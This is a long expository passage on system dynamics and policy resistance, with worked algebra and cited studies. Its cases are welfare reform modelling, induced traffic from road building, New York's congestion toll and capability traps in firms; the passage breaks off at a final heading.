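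The students' sketches of the number of people in the store show roughly how many got the direction wrong. In one pattern, the inflow rose but the number in the store kept falling because even more people were leaving. About 18 per cent of the students copied the rising inflow and drew the number rising. In another, the inflow fell while the store kept filling, and about 15 per cent drew it emptying. In a third, the store filled faster and faster. More than half of the students got this one wrong, but nearly all of those drew a straight rising line, so their error was in the shape and not the direction.

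The experiments on natural resources do show a consistent bias towards acting too little and too late. *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) describes a "wait and see" habit that leads people to overinvest and deplete the resource. Expert advice counteracted this habit in the laboratory, but most of the benefit disappeared when people also heard misleading advice to wait. A legislature with this bias would set fishing quotas too high. The remedy is to intervene earlier and more strongly, whereas people usually cite Forrester as a reason to intervene less.

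Misjudging a stock could lead officials to reverse a good policy. Cronin and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere as long as emissions exceed natural removal, and that most adults in earlier experiments thought concentrations would follow emissions. Suppose a country emits 10 units a year, of which nature removes 5, and then cuts its emissions to 8. The stock still grows by 3 units a year, so a voter who expected it to fall may conclude that the cut failed and vote to repeal it. None of these experiments measured how often people would do this.

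Legislatures also differ from laboratory subjects in ways that could make their decisions better or worse. They have advisers, past cases and months to decide, but they also face lobbyists and elections. Experimenters pick problems that they expect people to get wrong, so the error rates they find can't be applied to policy in general. Only a representative sample of legislatures' real decisions could show whether they choose the wrong direction more often than chance.

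## When does feedback cancel a policy, and when does it reverse one?

In system dynamics, "policy resistance" means a system's tendency to respond in ways that partly or wholly offset a policy. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also use the term for responses that make the original problem worse. These two outcomes need different explanations because, as simple algebra shows, a balancing loop can cancel a policy's effect but cannot by itself turn a benefit into lasting harm.

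### The algebra of offset and backfire

Suppose a policy has a direct effect D on its goal, and every unit of improvement that remains provokes a response that takes away g units. If x is the effect once the system has settled, then

x = D − gx, so x = D / (1 + g)

If D is 10 and g is 1, the settled effect x is 5. A stronger loop makes x smaller, down to 1 when g is 9, but no positive g makes x negative. The improvement causes the response, so the response would disappear if the improvement did.

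Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues give the example of a police campaign against drug dealers. Arrests reduce supply, which raises prices and attracts new dealers, who replace some of the lost supply. But if dealing has become riskier, people will take it up only while prices stay above their old level, so some of the reduction should last as long as the campaign continues.

Other responses, such as migration into Forrester's city, continue until they close a gap completely. Even a weak loop of this kind eventually cancels a policy's whole effect, and the loop's strength determines only how long the benefit lasts.

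A lasting reversal needs a second path from the policy to its goal, one that does harm whether or not the policy brings any improvement. If S is the size of this side effect, then

x = (D − S) / (1 + g)

| Side effect S | Settled effect when D = 10 and g = 1 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | Offset |
| 7 | 1.5 | Offset |
| 12 | −1 | Backfire |

The balancing loop halves the harm in the last row just as it halves the benefit in the others. The policy backfires exactly when S is larger than D. Forrester's job-training programme had such a side effect, because its publicity attracted unemployed people from other cities. A reinforcing loop has a negative g. If g were −0.5, the loop would double the effect in either direction, to 6 when S is 7 and to −4 when S is 12.

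Delay can make a policy look as if it has backfired when the harm is only temporary. Suppose the response keeps acting until the gap closes, so that each year's effect is the previous year's effect minus half the effect from the year before that. A policy with a direct effect of 10 then has effects of 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0 in its first eight years, followed by ever smaller swings around zero. An evaluator who arrived in year 5 would find the policy doing harm, but over the eight years the benefits total 25 and the harm totals 6.25.

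### Fixes that fail and shifting the burden

In the mid-1980s Jennifer Kemeny, Michael Goodman and Peter Senge built on Forrester's work to describe patterns of loops that recur in many systems. They called these patterns archetypes. There were eight at first, according to The Systems Thinker's *“Positive” Systems Archetypes*, and others later added two. Kim (2016), in *Systems Archetypes I*, also credits Sterman and Diehl, whose laboratory experiments the previous section described. Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) brought the archetypes to a wide audience.

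In "fixes that fail", a remedy relieves a problem at once, but a delayed side effect brings it back. In the algebra, D comes early and S comes late. The Systems Thinker's *Fixes that Fail* illustrates the pattern with a manager who wins a promotion by cutting inventory quickly. The low stocks later leave customers without products, and inventory climbs again. The company fires the manager's successor, although the first manager may have caused the trouble.

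That story is a general illustration, but the Cold War arms race is a historical case, which Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues take from Senge. The United States and the Soviet Union each built weapons to feel safer, and each treated the other's weapons as an outside threat instead of a response to its own. Kim's *Systems Archetypes at a Glance* puts such races under a separate archetype, "escalation", because they involve two parties. For either government alone, though, the sequence is a fix that fails. The loop does not prove that arming backfired, because a country that stayed unarmed while its rival built weapons might have been even less safe.

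In "shifting the burden", a remedy for the symptom weakens people's capacity for a more fundamental solution, so they come to depend on the remedy. The British system dynamicist Geoff Coyle described a hospital problem that fits this pattern, though he did not use the label, in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999). Elderly patients with fairly mild psychiatric disorders could normally manage at home but occasionally needed a short stay in hospital for proper food, hygiene and a course of medication. Up to a point, a longer stay kept them well for longer after they went home. Beyond that point they became practically institutionalised and might need to return sooner. Coyle learned this from a hospital consultant and thought that the exact relationship between length of stay and time at home could hardly be determined. The case is therefore good evidence that doctors recognised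 the problem, but it does not show how large the problem was.

A small example helps tell the two archetypes apart. Suppose a town has 10 cases of some problem each month and resolves 6 of them itself. An outside service takes on the other 4. Over the years, residents lose the habit of helping one another and resolve only 3, so the service has to take on 7. The number of unresolved cases is still zero, and someone who tracked only that number would see nothing wrong. If the service closes, 7 cases a month will go unresolved, compared with 4 before it opened.

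In "fixes that fail," the symptom returns while people are still using the remedy. In "shifting the burden," the symptom may stay low for years. The warning signs are that people need more and more of the remedy and can do less without it. This dependence doesn't necessarily mean the remedy has backfired. If the service in the example had never expanded beyond 4 cases, 3 would have gone unresolved each month, which is still better than 4.

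### More job placements, more families at risk

In 1996 the United States replaced open-ended federal support for poor families with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which limits a family to a total of five years of federal support. Researchers at the University at Albany then worked with welfare officials in three New York counties to model the possible effects. In one small model from this work, a side effect is large enough to reverse a policy's effect. Richardson, Andersen and Wu (2002) called this result the "swamping" insight in *Misattribution in Welfare Dynamics*.

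The model's two main stocks are families on TANF and families who have left TANF for work but could easily need it again. Most of the second group have temporary or badly paid jobs. After an average of ten months, a family in this group either moves into secure work or returns to TANF. Each family becomes more likely to return as more families share the support available to people in insecure jobs.

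Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues increased the capacity to place TANF families in jobs by 20 per cent. Families found work faster, but they overloaded the support meant to help them keep it. The number of families on TANF and the total number at risk both rose.

An invented example shows when this happens. Suppose 100 new families enter the system each month and 2,000 are in insecure jobs. Each month a tenth of those 2,000 leave insecure work, 100 for secure jobs and 100 for TANF. The families who find secure jobs leave the system for good, and as many new families enter, so the total at risk is steady. Better job placement then raises the number in insecure jobs to 2,200, and 220 leave that group each month.

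| Chance of returning to TANF | Return to TANF each month | Move into secure work each month | Change in total at risk each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (unchanged) | 110 | 110 | −10 |
| 52% | 114 | 106 | −6 |
| 60% | 132 | 88 | +12 |

The programme reduces the number of families at risk if their chance of returning stays below about 55 per cent, and increases it otherwise. In the last row, a reinforcing loop dominates. More families at risk put more load on the same support, so more families return.

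When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues held the chance of returning constant, the backfire disappeared and the extra placement capacity reduced the number of families on TANF, as officials would expect. When they only weakened the link between load and returns, the number on TANF settled at "a higher equilibrium", so a weaker link was apparently not enough to make the policy work. A 20 per cent increase in the later support alone reduced both the number on TANF and the total at risk, and a large enough increase kept additional job placement from backfiring.

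The result therefore depends on how steeply the chance of returning rises with load. The researchers took this relationship from meetings with experts, not from records of what happened to families.

The team also built a much larger model, which gave a milder result. In *Using Group Model Building to Inform Welfare Reform Policy-Making*, Zagonel (2003) used it to test a 25 per cent increase in resources for job services and for assessing and monitoring families in Nassau County. The increase reduced the welfare caseload by about 4 per cent, but more families relapsed and more remained somewhere in the welfare system than without it. The policy therefore made modest progress towards a smaller caseload but worked against the goal of freeing families from the risk of needing welfare. Spending on prevention and job retention reduced the caseload by a similar amount and also reduced the number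 of families in the system.

Zagonel later ran the larger model with actual unemployment figures up to 2002. Unemployment had risen, so the simulated TANF caseload rose too, while the real caseload kept falling by a surprisingly large amount. The two differed possibly because the officials had told the modellers that officials' efforts mattered little compared with the economy, and the modellers built this belief into the equations. The relationship behind the swamping result also came from expert judgement, so it could be just as wrong.

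The falling caseload does not refute the swamping result, however, because a family that reaches its time limit leaves the TANF caseload whether or not it has found secure work. The New York State Assembly reports that the state's caseload fell by 61 per cent between 1994 and 2004, but that people still disagree about whether the reforms reduced poverty. Testing the result would require following families after they leave welfare to see whether they relapse more often when support services are overloaded.

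### Can a diagram show which way a policy will go?

Archetypes are usually diagrams in which arrows link causes to effects and a plus or minus sign gives only the direction of each influence. The policies with side effects of 7 and 12 in the earlier table would have the same diagram, although one helps and the other does harm. Calling a programme a "fix that fails" therefore describes a way it could fail without showing that it does.

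A diagram in which the programme succeeds is just as easy to draw. In the welfare example, one could add an arrow showing that families gain experience in their first jobs and so become less likely to relapse. This is as plausible as the overloading of support services and has the opposite effect.

System dynamicists have argued since the early 1980s about how much one can learn from such diagrams without simulating them. Coyle thought it was sometimes wiser to stop at the diagram, because putting numbers on poorly understood relationships could produce "plausible nonsense". He pointed to models that multiply several uncertain influences. Three influences of 0.5 each have a product of 0.125, but if only the worst one matters, the answer should be 0.5. Forrester's equation for a city's attractiveness multiplies five influences. If each were 0.5, the product would be about 0.03, a sixteenth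 of what it would be if people judged a city by its worst feature.

Coyle's main example was a 1977 model of the collapse of Classic Maya civilisation. In the theory behind it, the elite responded to threats to their prestige by building monuments, which took workers away from farming. Food ran short, and the elite built more monuments, perhaps to placate the gods. Coyle thought the diagram of this theory was a useful account of how the collapse could have happened. But in the simulation about 3 million people died within ten years and the Maya became extinct, whereas millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today. The modellers also needed figures for which no evidence existed, such as a 75-year period over which the elite averaged their plans for monuments.

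Homer and Oliva (2001) replied in *Maps and models in system dynamics* that simulation nearly always adds value. The Maya example arguably supports them better than it supports Coyle. The diagram made the theory look sufficient, and only the simulation revealed a problem, though it could not show whether the theory or the invented numbers were at fault.

The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In *A Possible Method for Assessing The Relative Values*, Coyle accepted that people cannot reliably predict a system's behaviour from diagrams. He defended diagrams for other purposes, such as fitting a complicated problem onto one page and giving people an agenda for discussion. In his *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva* (2001), he acknowledged that both positions rested largely on personal experience and anecdote.

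Homer and Oliva have the better case on how to decide whether a policy will fall short or backfire, because the answer depends on how large the effects are. But a modeller who uses simulation can still choose the wrong loops. Richardson's *Concept Models* describes three tiny simulations that the Albany team showed to welfare officials in under half an hour. In each, families spent less time on assistance after the reform.

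| What the model included | What happened after the reform |
| --- | --- |
| Families moving between assistance and insecure jobs | Fewer on assistance, more in work |
| The same, with a limited number of jobs | Employment rose, then fell back somewhat |
| The same, with a time limit on assistance | Employment returned to about its original level, and a growing group had neither work nor assistance |

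Richardson notes that these additions moved the results from one end of the political spectrum to the other. He used the models to start a discussion and freely admitted that all three were wrong. A modeller who wanted to support or oppose the reform could have stopped at whichever model gave the result they wanted.

Homer later proposed a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. He suggested grading each piece of work by the evidence for its structure, the match between its behaviour and historical records, and how reliably people can test it. A diagram could never earn the top grade, but a simulation with little evidence behind it might be no more reliable than a well-developed diagram. People who knew the welfare system supplied the swamping model's structure, but the evidence for its behaviour is weak, so it would fall short of the top grade.

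## Does building roads fail to relieve traffic?

Road building is one of the few policies for which researchers can measure people's responses well, because governments have counted lanes and vehicles for decades.

Induced demand is the extra traffic that appears because a road has improved. Suppose a city widens a congested motorway and the rush-hour trip becomes faster. Drivers who had been using back streets move to the motorway, others stop leaving home at six to beat the queue, and some bus passengers start to drive. Over the next few years, people take jobs further away or buy houses further out. All of this slows the motorway again, until the delay is long enough to put off the next driver. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) points out that basic planning models allow drivers to change their route but keep the number of trips between any two places fixed.

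The American economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1962 that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways grows to fill whatever capacity they have. Officials were slow to take this into account. In 1994 the British government's Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) concluded that new roads generate traffic and that appraisals that ignored this could overstate a road's benefits.

### How much traffic a new lane brings

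Researchers express traffic's response to new roads as an elasticity, the percentage by which traffic grows when road capacity grows by 1 per cent. If a city adds 10 per cent more lanes and the elasticity is e, traffic per lane changes by a factor of 1.1<sup>e − 1</sup>.

| Elasticity | Extra traffic | Change in traffic per lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | −9.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | −4.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
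| 1.1 | 11.1% | +1.0% |

Below 1, the new lanes leave the road less crowded than it would have been without them. At 1, added traffic fully offsets the new lanes, and above 1, the widening leaves the lanes more crowded.

The best-known estimate of how driving changes with road capacity comes from Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*. They compared the length of interstate highway lanes in 228 American metropolitan areas with the distance people drove on them in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Comparing cities with each other gave an elasticity of 0.86, meaning that 1% more lane length went with about 0.86% more driving, while comparing changes within cities gave 1.00.

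Neither figure proves that roads cause traffic. A 2003 essay in Access Magazine objected that planners forecast traffic and build roads to meet it, so a correlation between the two might only reflect good planning. To address this, Duranton and Turner used instrumental variables, as Collins and Shester did for urban renewal. They predicted each area's highways from a 1947 national highway plan, the railways of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. The explorers looked for easy ways across the country without knowing where people would want to drive in 1993, but later road builders often followed their routes.

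With these instruments the elasticity was 1.03, higher than the estimate without them. This suggests that governments had tended to build roads in places with less demand for driving. If they had mainly built where demand was high, the instruments should have lowered the estimate.

The figure's margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.25, so 10 per cent more lanes could reduce or increase traffic per lane by about 2 per cent. Duranton and Turner had no good instrumental variables for major urban roads other than interstates, and their simpler estimates for those roads were between 0.67 and 0.89. The evidence therefore supports the view that extra traffic offsets almost all of the added capacity on interstates, and perhaps less of it on other main roads. It gives little support to the idea that widening usually makes American traffic worse.

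Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra interstate traffic came from.

| Source | Share of the extra traffic |
| --- | --- |
| Households driving more | 9–39% |
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other roads | 0–10% |

The four sources explain the whole increase only if each is at the top of its range. Migration, the response that mattered most in Forrester's model, is fairly small here. Drivers switching from other roads account for even less, so widening an interstate does little to reduce traffic on the streets around it.

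People can easily mistake a complete offset for backfire. Between 1983 and 2003, the average metropolitan area in the study added about 12 per cent to its interstate lanes, while traffic on them roughly doubled. At an elasticity of 1, the new lanes account for a rise of only about 12 per cent. Someone who used a road before and after its widening would probably remember it getting worse, but most of the added traffic would have come without the new lanes.

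The same thing happens with public transport. If a new bus service takes some drivers off the road, the space they leave attracts others. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that areas with more buses had less traffic on their interstates.

### Europe, Japan and roads outside cities

*Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2021) covers the 545 largest European cities and also finds an average elasticity close to 1. According to City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, this means that highway building left congestion roughly unchanged between 1985 and 2005.

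The European average hides a large difference between cities with and without tolls. SSTI's *Road pricing reduces induced demand* (2021) gives the elasticity as 1.9 in cities with no tolled highways and 0.3 in cities where every highway has a toll. Taken literally, these figures imply that adding 10 per cent more lanes would clearly backfire in cities without tolls, raising traffic per lane by 9 per cent, but would cut it by more than 6 per cent in fully tolled cities. But tolls tend to vary by country, and countries differ in many other ways, so tolls may not explain all of the gap.

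Japan's expressways also have an elasticity above 1. Hsu and Zhang (2014), in *The fundamental law of highway congestion revisited*, explain this by distinguishing between widening roads and extending them. An extension brings new places within reach, and people travelling to and from those places also use the old stretches, which have no new lanes, so speeds can fall. They found that this effect contributed more than the added lanes to pushing the elasticity above 1.

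Widening roads alone can reduce congestion for some years. Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used detectors in the road surface and found that Dutch widenings saved drivers substantial time over six years, even though traffic increased strongly. This does not necessarily contradict the American results, which compare whole metropolitan areas at ten-year intervals, because people can change their route within a week but may take a decade to respond by moving house.

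Recent work mostly questions how widely the standard elasticities apply. In *Investigating the Ability to Assess VMT Impacts of Rural Capacity-Enhancing Projects*, Dion, Patire and colleagues (2026) advise caution in applying urban elasticities to rural roads, where they found that population and employment were important influences on traffic. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), has commissioned research on whether lower elasticities suit non-interstate highways, and whether lane-miles are the right measure for bridges and tunnels. Widening a short bridge adds almost nothing to a region's lane-miles but may remove its worst bottleneck, so the usual calculation could badly underestimate the new traffic.

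### When a new road makes everyone late

Adding a road can lengthen everyone's trip even if nobody makes extra trips. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed this in 1968, and his paradox can occur even in a small network.

Suppose 3,000 people drive from a suburb to the city centre each morning. They can cross the north bridge and then take a ring road, or take a different ring road and then cross the south bridge. Each ring road takes 35 minutes, however busy it is. Each bridge takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 15 minutes and the whole trip takes 50.

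The city now builds a two-minute link from the far end of the north bridge to the start of the south bridge, so a driver can cross both bridges and skip both ring roads. The first to try it gets to work in 32 minutes (15 + 2 + 15), and the others follow. Once all 3,000 drivers cross both bridges, each bridge takes 30 minutes and the trip takes 62. Nobody gains by going back to an old route, because a bridge and a ring road now take 65 minutes. Everyone would save 12 minutes if the city closed the link.

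Whether the link helps depends on how busy the network is, not only on its layout. With 1,500 drivers, the same link would shorten the trip from 42.5 minutes to 32. Duranton and Turner mention Braess's paradox only in a footnote, where they set such cases aside as "pathological."

The Downs-Thomson paradox, named after Downs and the British transport economist J. Michael Thomson, involves public transport. Suppose 10,000 commuters choose between driving and a train. Driving takes 16 minutes on an empty road, plus one minute for every 100 drivers. The train takes 40 minutes if everyone uses it, but the operator runs fewer trains as passengers leave, which adds a minute for every 500 people who drive instead. People switch until both trips take the same time, which is 46 minutes, with 3,000 people driving.

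The city then widens the road by a quarter, so that it takes 125 drivers to add a minute.

| Situation | Drivers | Minutes by car | Minutes by train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the widening | 3,000 | 46 | 46 |
| Just after it | 3,000 | 40 | 46 |
| After people switch, same train service | 3,750 | 46 | 46 |
| After people switch, fewer trains | 4,000 | 48 | 48 |

If the operator keeps the train service as it was, the offset is complete and everyone is back to 46 minutes. The service cuts cause a backfire, in which even the drivers lose two minutes. A city can avoid the backfire by paying the operator to maintain the service. The paradox also requires many people who could easily travel by either car or train, so it is more plausible in a big city with busy commuter trains than in most American suburbs.

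### Are the extra trips worth anything?

Defenders of road building reply that a new lane is useful even if traffic fills it, because more people are getting to work or moving goods. They argue that delays alone do not show whether the lane was worth its cost.

This is right in principle, but the size of the benefit depends on who gains. Suppose a trip costs a driver $10 in time and fuel, and a widening permanently cuts this to $8. A thousand existing drivers save $2 each, or $2,000 a day in total. Another 200 people, who would not make the trip for $10 but will for $8, start driving and gain about $1 each on average, or $200 a day. If traffic instead grows until the trip costs $10 again, the existing drivers gain nothing, and the new drivers are making trips worth barely more than they cost. *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel*, a paper from the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, likewise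 argues that these added trips bring fairly small benefits, because they are the ones people are most willing to give up, and that they also add to costs that fall on others.

The defenders' case is stronger when the benefit is something other than speed. A commuter who can leave at eight instead of six is better off even if the eight o'clock traffic moves no faster. A road extension may also give a family a choice of cheaper homes or a firm a choice of suppliers, and congestion measures don't include these benefits.

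Ossokina and colleagues calculated that the benefits of the Dutch widenings covered 40 per cent of their construction costs within six years. At that rate, ignoring interest, a widening would pay for itself in 15 years, but it may never do so if induced traffic uses up the time savings first.

### What happened when New York charged drivers

Duranton and Turner concluded that charging for road use was the main option left for reducing congestion. On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, the first scheme of its kind in the United States. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subway and buses, collects the toll.

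The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) covers most of the first year of tolling. Vehicle entries fell by 11 per cent and the distance driven inside the zone by 7.1 per cent. Speeds rose by 4.6 per cent compared with the year before, and by 23 per cent on the morning crossings into the zone.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that New York's toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. To estimate speeds without the toll, they used Google Maps data to compare the city with a weighted combination of other large American cities. The gain fell from 15 per cent in the first four months to 10 per cent after that, probably because some drivers noticed the faster streets and came back, as they do when a new lane opens. The decline stopped there because returning drivers still had to pay the toll,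 whereas a new lane gives drivers no reason to stay away until the delay returns.

Cook and colleagues found that traffic also sped up on roads just outside the zone. Opponents had warned that the toll would push traffic into other neighbourhoods, and most economists in one survey taken before it began were uncertain whether those roads would get busier. Where at least 80 per cent of drivers were on trips that passed through the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 per cent. They rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent even on highways and main roads with few such drivers. Each driver on an untolled trip saves little time, but there are so many of these trips that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

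*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) reports very different results, with 41.7 per cent less traffic on tolled streets than on streets further north in Manhattan, and 25 per cent more on the East River bridges. The 41.7 per cent figure deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with the MTA's counts, which show an 11 per cent fall in entries.

Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's health department found no difference in air quality that it could attribute to the toll. Pollution also did not increase near highways outside the zone, although the official environmental assessments had projected that it would.

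Traffic had not crept back by the autumn of 2026. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of the MTA's counts, found that weekday entries to the zone between March and mid-September were 3.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 per cent, while taxis and ride-hailing cars, which pay a smaller charge per trip, rose by 2 per cent. Yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. Taxis might have been slower still without the toll, but fewer entries do not guarantee faster streets. Entries have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, and taxis still slowed through the 2010s.

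Delay had been the drawback, or "negative counterbalance" in Forrester's term, that kept more drivers off Manhattan's streets, and the toll replaced some of that delay with a payment. Time spent in a queue benefits nobody, while the toll raised more than $550 million in its first year for the MTA's building projects, according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel, cleaner air*. However, the toll deters people who are short of money, rather than those who are short of time. Cook and colleagues found that traffic sped up for both rich and poor neighbourhoods, but people who stopped driving into Manhattan to save $9 don't benefit from the faster trip.

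## Why do some good policies make things worse before better?

A factory that stops a machine to service it loses output that day but gains it back later because the machine breaks down less often. Forrester thought this conflict between early and late effects was typical of social systems. Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies, which keep records of output, costs and repairs.

### The capability trap

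Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe a pattern they call the capability trap. An organisation's output depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour. Hourly output depends on capability, a stock that grows with maintenance, training and better methods, and shrinks as machines wear out and skilled people leave.

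When output falls short, managers press for more. Staff first cut their breaks and work overtime, and then take time from maintenance and learning. Output rises at once, because a machine that misses its service keeps running. Over the following months capability declines, output falls short again, and managers press harder, so staff take even more time from maintenance. This cycle is a form of shifting the burden, in which the quick remedy weakens the lasting one.

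Suppose a firm's staff work 40 hours a week. They spend 32 hours on production, which yields 100 units, and 8 on upkeep, which is just enough to keep capability steady. The manager moves the 8 upkeep hours to production, and capability then decays by 2 per cent a month.

| Months after the move | Capability | Units per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100% | 100 |
| 0 | 100% | 125 |
| 6 | 89% | 111 |
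| 12 | 78% | 98 |
| 24 | 62% | 77 |

Output immediately rises by 25 per cent but drops below its old level after about 11 months. Total production since the move stays ahead of the old schedule for nearly two years, so a manager promoted after 18 months would leave with a record of success.

A new manager arrives in month 24 and can leave things alone, return 8 hours to upkeep, or devote 16 hours to upkeep and learning. In this example, 16 hours would raise capability by 2 per cent a month.

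| Months after the decision | No change | 8 hours of upkeep | 16 hours of upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77 | 62 | 46 |
| 12 | 60 | 62 | 59 |
| 24 | 47 | 62 | 74 |
| 36 | 37 | 62 | 94 |

Both reforms sharply reduce output at first. Returning 8 hours cuts output by a fifth, and output never recovers because 8 hours are only enough to stop the decay. This reform is better than no change after 11 months, though a before-and-after comparison would make it look like a failure. Under the 16-hour reform, output overtakes that in the first column after about 13 months but takes 26 months to return to 77 units.

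### Why managers blame the workers

Managers miss the trap because the results of their own pressure mislead them. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who thinks staff are slacking and demands the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that each person had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure.

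When output later falls, the pressure that caused the drop is months in the past, so the manager assumes that staff have slacked off again. Staff also hide their shortcuts to avoid admitting that they can't meet their targets. If the manager finds out, he or she sees this as proof that staff can't be trusted and monitors them more closely. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error.

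*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on 64 interviews with 56 people, company records and observation. Its main evidence comes from a division of an American carmaker that made electronic components. Supervisors whose managers judged them on daily output built up secret stocks of parts so that their lines could always run at full speed. Product engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. Senior managers blamed the failure of a new design process on undisciplined engineers, while the engineers said they had never had time to learn it.

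The interviews are good evidence that the two sides explained the same failure differently. They are weaker evidence that pressure caused it, since the people interviewed already knew how events had turned out.

### Evidence from factories

The carmaker's division had tried two reforms under the same executive. One aimed to cut the time parts spent in the factory, which fell from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other was the new design process, and none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their work.

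Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. A product took less than a month to pass through the factory, so improvements showed up quickly and freed time for more. A design project took over three years, and engineers had to keep meeting deadlines while they learned the new methods. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the two programmes because one had succeeded dramatically and the other had not, and the programmes differed in other ways. For example, the first design teams lacked computers powerful enough to run the new software.

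In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game for staff, in which planned maintenance first raised costs and reduced running time. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent. At 23 comparable plants that had not, costs rose by 7 per cent. These are actual costs, but nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so the plants that joined may have had better managers.

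A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, the clearest measurement of an early loss in any of these cases. Pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12, and a buyer saved the refinery from closure in 1998. Some of the gain may predate the programme, because the count of pump failures starts in 1991.

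The 2001 paper illustrates the trap with smooth curves from simulations of a hypothetical process. The simulations show that the explanation is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. The same caution applies to *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract that suggests the pattern also lies behind child abuse, a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and the problems of American health care.

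### When success causes the loss

A quality programme that was working still hurt Analog Devices, a maker of integrated circuits. The company began the programme in 1987. By July 1990 defects in shipped products had fallen from 500 to 50 per million, and the share of usable chips had risen from 26 to 51 per cent. Over roughly the same period its share price fell from $18.75 to $6.25, and the company made the first layoffs in its history.

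Sterman, Repenning and Kofman argue in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (1994) that the factories improved much faster than product development did. The factories could soon make more chips with the same staff, but the company had too few new products to create demand for the extra chips. The spare capacity hurt profits, and staff learned from the layoffs that improvement could put them out of work. Art Schneiderman, who ran the programme, said the number of improvement teams grew until the layoffs, after which the effort stalled. On-time delivery, which had risen from 70 to 96 per cent, had fallen to 89 per cent by July 1992.

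The defects, share price and layoffs are on record, but the claim that spare capacity linked them rests on a simulation fitted to the company's data. A recession in the semiconductor industry also hurt Analog, although Analog did worse than the industry overall. Operating profit recovered from $6.2 million in 1990 to $26 million in 1992, but the company had also restructured and bought a competitor, so the recovery is not clear evidence that the quality programme raised profits.

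### A leaking university

In *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, Lyneis and Sterman (2016) studied the upkeep of MIT's buildings. In 2007, engineers found $1.4 billion of overdue maintenance. Staff spent over 85 per cent of their maintenance hours responding to breakdowns and complaints, and some systems heated and cooled the same building at the same time. These findings come from inspections, work records and 30 interviews.

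Lyneis and Sterman compared remedies in a simulation that runs to 2030. An extra $5 million a year for maintenance from 2010 to 2015 raised the share of preventive work from about 8 to nearly 30 per cent, but the gain disappeared when the money stopped. Spending $750 million on renovation over five years also failed, because decay resumed afterwards. They compare the task to bailing out a leaking ship, where the crew must remove water faster than it comes in. The policy that worked in the model combined $150 million a year of uninterrupted renovation with extra maintenance, efficient equipment and reinvestment of the energy savings.

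That combination was worth $98.5 million more than sustained renovation alone, after discounting future savings. This does not show that the renovation would save more than the $3 billion it costs by 2030. Adding only the temporary maintenance money to sustained renovation produced early losses and later savings, but a net loss of $2.9 million, so a policy that makes things worse before better is not always worth adopting.

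Some good policies help from the start. For example, MIT spent about $150,000 repairing and adjusting the systems in its biology building and immediately began saving about $360,000 a year.

### The J-curve

Economists call a fall followed by a larger rise a J-curve, after the shape of its graph. Lyneis and Sterman mention currency devaluation as an example. Suppose a country's imports and exports are each worth 100, and a devaluation makes imports 10 per cent more expensive. Until buyers react, imports cost 110 and the country has a trade deficit of 10. If it later imports 10 per cent less and exports 10 per cent more, imports cost 99, exports bring in 110, and the deficit becomes a surplus of 11.

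The productivity J-curve applies the idea to new technology. A firm that installs new software has to train people and reorganise their work. If staff spend a tenth of their time on this for a year, output per worker falls by about a tenth, even though the firm is building skills that will be useful later. Its accounts record the hours but not the skills, so part of the measured loss is an investment.

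But the curve is a J only if the policy succeeds. A firm whose software never becomes useful has the same poor first year as one whose software eventually does. The carmaker's engineers put effort into learning new design tools, but most of the promised gain never came.

### Telling an early loss from a failure

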